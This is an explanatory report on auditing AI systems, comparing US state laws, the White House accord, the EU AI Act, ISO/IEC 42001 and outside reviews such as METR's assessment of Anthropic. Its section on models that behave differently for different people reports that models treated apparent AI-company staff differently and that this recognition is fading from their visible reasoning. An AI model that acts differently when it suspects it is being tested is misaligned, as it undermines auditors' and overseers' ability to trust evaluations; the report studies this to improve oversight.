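| California SB 53 | No | Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing risks. |
| New York RAISE Act | No | It imposes similar duties from January 2027. |
| California SB 813 | No | As first proposed, it offered developers voluntary certification by private bodies that the state had approved. |
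| California AB 1405 | No | As proposed, it sets up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | It deals with independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems, but doesn't oblige developers to use one. |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are still useful to auditors, who can compare a company's published framework with its records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that such laws generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks, whereas Illinois adds independent verification. Under SB 53, a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact.

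SB 813 and AB 1405 address different weaknesses. SB 813 originally offered certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits, which would encourage them to volunteer for certification but also to look for a lenient certifier. A register like the one in AB 1405 would help most in a state that requires audits, such as Illinois, which has no register. California has considered a register without requiring audits.

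A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. If the state's emergency agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent requirements, including outside audits, developers can comply with that instead. A voluntary promise to the federal government probably wouldn't qualify.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on such promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

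The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

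The auditor may therefore start a month before the standards exist. Starting early could help, because the auditor can point out when a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging partly their own work. The companies also write the standards, so the six auditors may each test something different.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and keep its promise even if the auditor's report took three years. The dated commitments also don't include publishing the report or giving the auditor any particular access. A company that wanted outsiders to take its audit seriously could announce the scope, criteria and publication date when it names the auditor.

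The government is also preparing to examine models itself. An executive order of June 2026 required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). But the White House does not plan to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Without the criteria, a customer who hears that the government examined a model can't tell what it looked for or what would have counted as a failure. There may still be good reasons to keep some tests secret, especially those involving weapons.

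### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act would cover the X-ray company if it sold its model to European hospitals. The act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in one of eight listed areas, such as hiring or education, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under other EU laws. Some narrow uses in the listed areas are exempt.

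The act has an article on each of three criteria in this audit:

- **Transparency (Article 13).** The provider has to give the organizations that use the system clear instructions, including its accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. At the X-ray company, this should include the weaker result on the fourth portable machine.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People have to be able to override the system's output and stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. An off switch that leaves the hospital with a blank queue would probably fail. Overseers also have to be able to stay aware of automation bias.
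- **Robustness (Article 15).** The system has to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults, and protected against attacks such as tampering with the training data. The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure.

Article 9 covers much of verification by requiring providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds set beforehand. This would rule out lowering a threshold after a disappointing result and presenting it as the original one. The act also requires technical documentation, automatic logs and a quality management system, so an assessor has records to examine.

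The EU calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, providers do this assessment themselves in seven of the eight listed areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider that has fully applied official European standards or specifications may choose between self-assessment and a notified body, a private organization that a government has authorized to do such assessments. Other biometrics providers must use a notified body.

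AI in medical devices is assessed under the medical device rules. Those rules generally require a notified body for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the X-ray company would almost certainly need one. A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants can do its own assessment, although its mistakes may affect far more people. That assessment still produces documentation that a regulator can demand later, but no outsider has to read it before the software is used.

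A notified body can get full access to the training and test data where its work requires it. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can also examine the model's parameters, but only if every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. Its assessment combines a process audit with a product audit, whereas the Illinois audit is mainly a process audit.

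The public sees much less. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, and most systems in the listed areas go into an EU database. The act doesn't require anyone to publish the assessment report. A hospital that wants to know how the notified body tested the portable machines has to ask the X-ray company, ideally before signing the contract.

These requirements do not apply yet. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved their start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The delay was partly because the European standards were not ready, and providers would have had to decide what "appropriate" robustness meant without them.

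### General-purpose models in the EU

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. All providers have to document their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" also have to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce the risks. The EU presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

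Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, providers test their models internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and when the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of auditors, but it means a signatory could release a risky model without any outside test.

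The code and the Illinois act cover different parts of an audit. Under the code, outsiders test what a model can do, but nobody outside the company has to check every year that it followed its own procedures. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't have to test a model. The Commission can fill some of the gap by demanding documents and evaluating models itself or through independent experts.

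The public may see only part of the results. The provider reports in detail to the Commission's AI Office and publishes summaries when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

*ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) is a voluntary standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organization uses to direct its work on AI. Any organization that develops or uses AI can ask a certification body for an audit. The auditor checks, for example, whether the organization assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, does internal audits and corrects any problems it finds. The standard also lists 38 controls, including documented measures for verification and validation, event logs and information for users. An organization may leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

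*ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) sets requirements for the certification bodies, such as what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. This partly solves the problem Illinois leaves open, because a customer can ask whether the certifier is accredited under the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full ones. The certification body confirms what the certificate covers, but the certified organization doesn't have to publish the audit report.

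The certificate applies to the management system, not to any model. If the X-ray company's model missed half of the collapsed lungs in images from portable machines, the auditor would expect the company to notice and respond, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for the model.

The company also chooses the scope of its certification. It might certify only the team that builds its customer support chatbot and advertise that it is "ISO 42001 certified". A hospital should therefore read the scope on the certificate and ask which controls the company left out. A certificate is also not enough to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality management standard for that purpose.

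### Which criteria does each instrument test?

The table shows how far each instrument involves checking the four criteria. It leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they require no outside audit.

| Instrument | Robustness | Transparency | Intervenability | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Indirectly, through the developer's own plan for reducing catastrophic risks | Yes, including whether the developer published the required reports | Indirectly, because the framework has to cover models that get around oversight | Yes, for compliance and internal controls |
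| White House accord | Depends on each company's standards | No dated commitment to publish audit results | Depends on each company's standards | An external auditor, but no common criteria |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often by the provider alone |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, for safeguards against systemic risks | Yes, mainly toward the AI Office and business customers | Partly, because loss of control is one of the risks to assess | Yes, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
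| ISO/IEC 42001 | Checks the procedure, with no required result | Checks procedures for informing users and others | Checks roles and procedures for responsible use | Checks that the organization defines and documents its measures |

Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems directly address all four criteria. But the provider has to decide what number counts as "appropriate", and for most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company has to approve that number before the system goes on sale.

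Intervenability gets the least direct attention elsewhere. An auditor under the Illinois act can confirm that a developer described how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight, and that it followed that description. If the developer never promised to practice shutting down a training run, the auditor can't cite any explicit requirement in the act to request a drill.

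## Does passing an audit show that a model is trustworthy?

Passing an audit shows that a model or its developer met certain requirements when the auditor checked. People who call a model trustworthy usually also expect it to work in situations nobody tested and to keep working after the next update. How far an audit supports those expectations depends on what the auditor examined. In Illinois, for example, auditors will check whether a frontier developer follows its own rules but won't have to test any model.

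### The case for auditing the process

Auditors have good reason to examine procedures, because no test can cover every situation. Suppose hospitals use the X-ray model with 12 types of machine and three exposure settings, on patients of both sexes and five age groups, who may have any of 20 conditions (all invented numbers). That makes

12 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 20 = 7,200

combinations. To support a failure limit of 5% for each one separately, the company would need at least 59 scans of every combination, or 424,800 in total, and the model would have to rank all of them correctly. Some combinations are so rare that no hospital has 59 scans. For a chatbot, nobody can even list the combinations. An auditor who knows how the company chooses its data and investigates failures has at least some evidence about the cases nobody tested.

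Sound controls can also outlast any one model. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of roughly 110 days between major releases of frontier models. At that pace, a company that has one model tested each year leaves out two or three others. An annual audit of how the company tests and approves models can cover all of them.

Process evidence also becomes more important as models become more capable. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, testing it supports the claim that it is safe in that respect. Once it can help, safety depends on the safeguards around it and on who can access versions without them. Gomez and colleagues point out that a model's refusals offer no protection against someone who steals its parameters.

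Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody notices. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap affected its risk assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Testing the model itself wouldn't necessarily reveal such a gap, but regularly checking that each safeguard is operating probably would.

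### Good records and a faulty model

The main objection to process audits is that a company can follow every step and still build a model that fails.

In an invented example, the X-ray company's labeling instructions list nine urgent conditions, all in the lungs or heart. They omit air under the diaphragm, which can be a sign of a hole in the stomach or bowel that needs urgent surgery. The radiologists follow the instructions, a second engineer reviews all the code, and the company sets its threshold before the test, so the process auditor finds no exceptions. But the model has learned to rank scans with this sign as non-urgent, and it puts them near the bottom of the queue.

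The company's own test doesn't reveal the fault either, because its labels come from the same instructions. An auditor could find it by asking independent radiologists to mark urgent scans without giving them the list. This would test the requirement itself, which checking for compliance can't do.

Frontier developers' requirements can be incomplete too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, according to the study, and some of the frameworks may have changed since. The study also found many commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. An audit confirming that a company followed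 such a framework may therefore show very little about whether its models are trustworthy.

### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a broader argument against relying on audits in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can't check everything a large organization does, so they check its system of controls instead. The organization responds by producing paperwork that the auditors can check. Sometimes it keeps this paperwork separate from the real work, which carries on as before. In other cases it reorganizes the work around the audit, and staff neglect whatever is hard to document. Either way, outsiders feel reassured, even if the work is no better. When something goes wrong, people tend to demand more audits rather than ask whether the earlier ones helped.

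Verma and colleagues quote a similar observation by Pentland, who wrote in 1993 that auditing turns something untrustworthy into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". That comfort is useful if the audited organization deserves it. But the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

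The X-ray company's code review could become a ritual in this sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 34 of its 40 training runs have an approval on time in the first year. Reviewers spend about 20 minutes on each change and catch 12 of 20 errors that the auditor planted. The auditor criticizes the six exceptions, and the company tells everyone that no approval may be late. A year later, all 40 runs have an approval on time, but reviewers spend two minutes on each change and catch only five of 20 planted errors. The on-time approval rate has risen from 85% to 100%, but the review has become much worse at catching errors.

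Power's argument explains how audits can become empty, but not how often they do. A law that has been in force for a few years can help answer that.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

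Wright, Muenster and colleagues measured the law's early effects in *Null Compliance* (2024). A team of 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law gives employers broad discretion to decide that a tool isn't covered, for instance because a person has the final say. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell which explanation is right. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

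Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a poor result also has an incentive to conclude that its tool isn't covered and not publish the audit. The published results are therefore weak evidence about the tools in general.

The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies for an audit published in December 2025 and found at least 17 cases of potential noncompliance. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The state auditors also tested how the city's hotline handled complaints, and about three quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

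Power worried about audits that everyone performs but that have little effect. In New York, though, few employers appear to have published an audit at all. The same may not happen with frontier developers, because there are only a handful and a regulator would notice a missing report. But a frontier developer can also interpret its duties narrowly, and a regulator that waits for complaints may not find out.

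### Linking the process to the model

One reply to Power is that a ritual is harder to sustain when the auditor checks each procedure against its results. If the X-ray company says its filters don't remove too many portable scans, the auditor can test the model on portable scans. If the model fails, the auditor looks for the control that should have caught the fault. The auditor can also plant errors in the code to see whether the review finds them, which a list of approvals wouldn't show.

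A calculation with invented numbers shows why both kinds of evidence help. Suppose 20% of models like this one have a serious fault. A process audit passes 90% of the sound models and 50% of the faulty ones, while a product test passes 95% and 20%. The chance that a model has a serious fault after passing the process audit alone is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

After passing only the product test, it is

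0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%.

After passing both, it is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.8%.

The last figure assumes that errors in the process audit and the product test are independent. They aren't if both rely on the labeling instructions that omit air under the diaphragm. A model with this fault then passes both, and the second pass adds no evidence about the fault. The auditor should therefore look for product evidence that doesn't depend on the company's assumptions, such as what later happened to patients whose scans the model ranked low.

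A reviewer can also agree with a developer's conclusion but find the evidence for it inadequate. METR (2026) did so in May 2026, when it published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

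METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. Its own tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's argument was weak enough that a reader might have wrongly inferred from it that the model was dangerous, and reading only the conclusion would not have revealed that weakness.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

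METR also objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself. METR examined this directly later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

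METR was estimating a rate of progress, not auditing against fixed requirements, but its work is a good example of what outsiders can learn with unusually deep access. The table shows the main estimates, mostly as multiples of Anthropic's rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
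| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Staff's informal estimates of how much faster AI made their own work | About 12 times |

The figure in the last row measures something different. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run or try ten ideas that don't work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very loose evidence.

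METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. Most of the METR team supported the overall estimate of about two.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

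In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor who only checked whether each sentence had a supporting record might have accepted it. But the private version would have given readers a much better idea of how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

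METR had limited access. Its staff neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

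Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, which is the largest limit for readers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding, which may be the most important one for anyone worried about losing control of AI development.

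Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is some reassurance that METR didn't badly misread the data but no substitute for the data itself. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

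### What companies did about outside findings

Even a sound finding does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. It covered 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

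Most of the findings didn't call for action from a particular company. The researchers identified 211 adverse findings about specific models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

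The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored all these findings. A company that quietly fixed a fault, or fixed it without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, for example, the true response rate would be

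(25 + 77)/179 ≈ 57%

instead of 14%. Some companies may also have replaced a model before the evaluators published their findings about it. On the other hand, a documented response isn't necessarily an effective one, and a company that announces a new safeguard may not have solved the problem.

The study therefore measures whether outsiders can see companies respond. This still matters, because a hospital that reads about a fault in the X-ray model needs to know whether the company fixed it. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. A simple version would require the company to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date. The company could still disagree with the auditor, but readers would know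 its position.

### Models that behave differently for different people

An auditor's test is useful only if the model behaves similarly when other people use it. Transluce's August 2026 experiment suggests that models don't always do this, since they were on average slightly more cautious with users who seemed to work for AI companies.

An auditor can look for such an effect by sending each request to a language model twice, once as an AI company's employee and once as an ordinary customer. In an invented example with 1,000 borderline requests, the model treats both users the same in 976 cases, refuses only the employee in 18 and refuses only the customer in six. The employee's refusal rate is just 1.2 percentage points higher. But if the user's identity made no difference, the 24 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about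 2% of the time.

A small average difference may be harmless, or it may be concentrated in the most dangerous requests. The auditor should therefore read the 18 cases in which the model refused only the employee. If any of them is a request for instructions for making a weapon, an auditor who had tested the model only as an employee would have thought it safer than it is.

This behavior has also become harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they recognized who they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. He added, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

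Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, suggests sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help people anticipate new problems. A sample of real conversations shows how the model responds to its usual customers, but it may not include anyone trying to build a weapon. An auditor therefore also needs tests that cover rare events, and needs the sample to check whether those tests are realistic.

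The X-ray model receives only images, so it has much less information for telling an audit from normal use. But even an image can contain clues, such as a label that appears only on a hospital's real scans. The auditor should therefore use scans that look exactly like those the hospital sends every day.

### How quickly findings expire

Test results apply to the version the auditor tested. If the X-ray company retrains its model, the score for checkpoint 12 is no longer evidence about the model in use, unless the company shows that retraining couldn't have affected the score. Findings about procedures and people can last longer. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels, and the examples in the table apply their ratings to the X-ray company.

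| Level | Example of a finding | What could make it out of date | Speed of aging | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint 12 meets its threshold on portable scans. | Retraining; a new type of machine | Fast | High |
| System | Alerts about wrong rankings reach the night shift. | New monitoring software; a change of phone number | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Only the medical director may approve an exception. | A new owner; a reorganization | Slow | Low |

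System-level findings fall in between in how long they stay accurate, because logging, access controls and monitoring usually change more slowly than models do. Gomez and colleagues expect findings from an audit of all three levels to stay accurate longest, since an auditor may notice a failure at one level through evidence from another. Auditing all three levels also costs the most. Nobody seems to have measured how long audit findings stay accurate.

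Governance findings can go out of date, though, because companies can change their rules whenever they like. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A change like this can be harder to notice than a retrained model, which has a new hash, because a committee that has stopped asking difficult questions can still meet on the same day and file the same kind of minutes.

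A test can also lose its value even if the model doesn't change. Attackers find new methods, or models become so good at a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Bot Mutiny notes that this is increasingly true of the benchmarks METR relied on at Anthropic. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a test of research skills, the company can't use the test to show that its latest model is still below a danger threshold.

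Audits take time. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on November 5, 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it covered. That is about as long as the estimated gap between major releases. The auditor can help readers judge whether a finding still applies by stating what would make it outdated. For the X-ray model, the portable-scan result might hold until the next retraining, and the finding about night-shift alerts might hold until the hospital changes its monitoring software or staffing.
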